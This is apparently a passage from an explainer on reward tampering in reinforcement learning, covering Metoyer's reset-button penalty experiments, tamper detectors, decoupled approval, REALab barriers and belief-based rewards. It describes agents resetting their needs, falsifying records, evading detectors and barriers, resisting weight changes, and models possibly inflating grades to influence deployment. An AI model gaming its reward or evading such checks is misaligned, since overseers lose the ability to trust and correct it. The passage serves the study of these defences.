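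Metoyer tried deducting reward each time the agent pressed the reset button, in the DoorKey setting with slow growth and normalisation. With no deduction, 1 of 20 runs solved the task. With a deduction of 0.01 per press, 3 runs solved it, and with 0.1 or 1, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would be too little. Agents learned more slowly with that deduction, averaging a success rate of about 60% over training, compared with 90% when they had no reset button.

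How quickly the needs grow helps explain the difference. If nothing else relieves them, they add up to a drive of 0.01 about ten steps after a reset and 0.1 about thirty steps after. When each press subtracts 0.01 from the reward, the immediate relief from another press soon exceeds that amount. When each press subtracts 0.1, an agent that takes the shortest path can finish any of the sampled layouts before another press is worthwhile.

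To set a deduction that deters tampering, a designer has to know which action is the tampering and how many points it could save the agent. Metoyer knew both. A deduction that works for a drive-reduction reward could be far too small for a level penalty, because one lasting reset might save the agent thousands of points. The agent might also find a way to tamper that the designer didn't think to penalize.

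A program could try to recognise tampering in general. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) includes a comparison in which a neural network learns to detect tampering from labelled examples, and the agent receives a penalty when the network detects it. The detector still depends on its examples, and an agent could learn to tamper in ways it misses.

The paper's title refers to another approach, in which a supervisor gives feedback on a separately chosen action instead of the one the agent took. If the agent's action corrupts the feedback, the false approval goes to some other action, so the agent has less reason to repeat the tampering. This requires someone to judge actions the agent did not take. Separating a model's grades from its reward is a simpler step in the same direction, but Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might still inflate their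 grades to influence whether people deploy them.

Designers can also block the agent's access to the signal. *REALab* (2020) describes a simulated world for studying tampering, where designers can put the parts that carry feedback out of easy reach and add checks. In a warehouse, the fatigue counter could be on a separate computer that the packer cannot write to. Everitt and colleagues doubt that such barriers will hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around them.

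Even a perfect barrier around the counter would leave some ways to influence it. A packer must be able to lower its fatigue by resting, or the signal would never correct itself. If the counter treats any pause as rest, the packer could lower its fatigue by pausing for one second after every box. The designer therefore has to define rest in a way that the agent cannot fake.

Everitt and colleagues propose instead removing the agent's incentive to rewrite its reward function, by having it judge future outcomes by its present function. A packer that set its fatigue weight to zero could later earn 140 points for a shift of 140 boxes. By its present weight of 2, that same shift is worth only 60 points, so the change does not look attractive. The agent might still resist a designer who wanted to change the weight, unless the designer also made it ignore how such changes would affect its later behaviour.

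A suggested remedy for false inputs is to base reward on what the agent believes about the world. A packing agent that enters 100 boxes in the record still believes it packed 60, so the false entry adds nothing to its reward. The designer would need to read the agent's beliefs correctly, which is difficult with a large neural network.

Basing reward on beliefs would not stop Metoyer's agents from resetting their needs, because an agent that presses the button can correctly believe that its needs are zero. Unlike a box count, which can be checked against the boxes, a need stored only as a number can't be checked against anything else. A designer could instead recalculate fatigue each time from a log of the packer's work. Resetting the number would then have no lasting effect, but the packer would have a reason to falsify the log.
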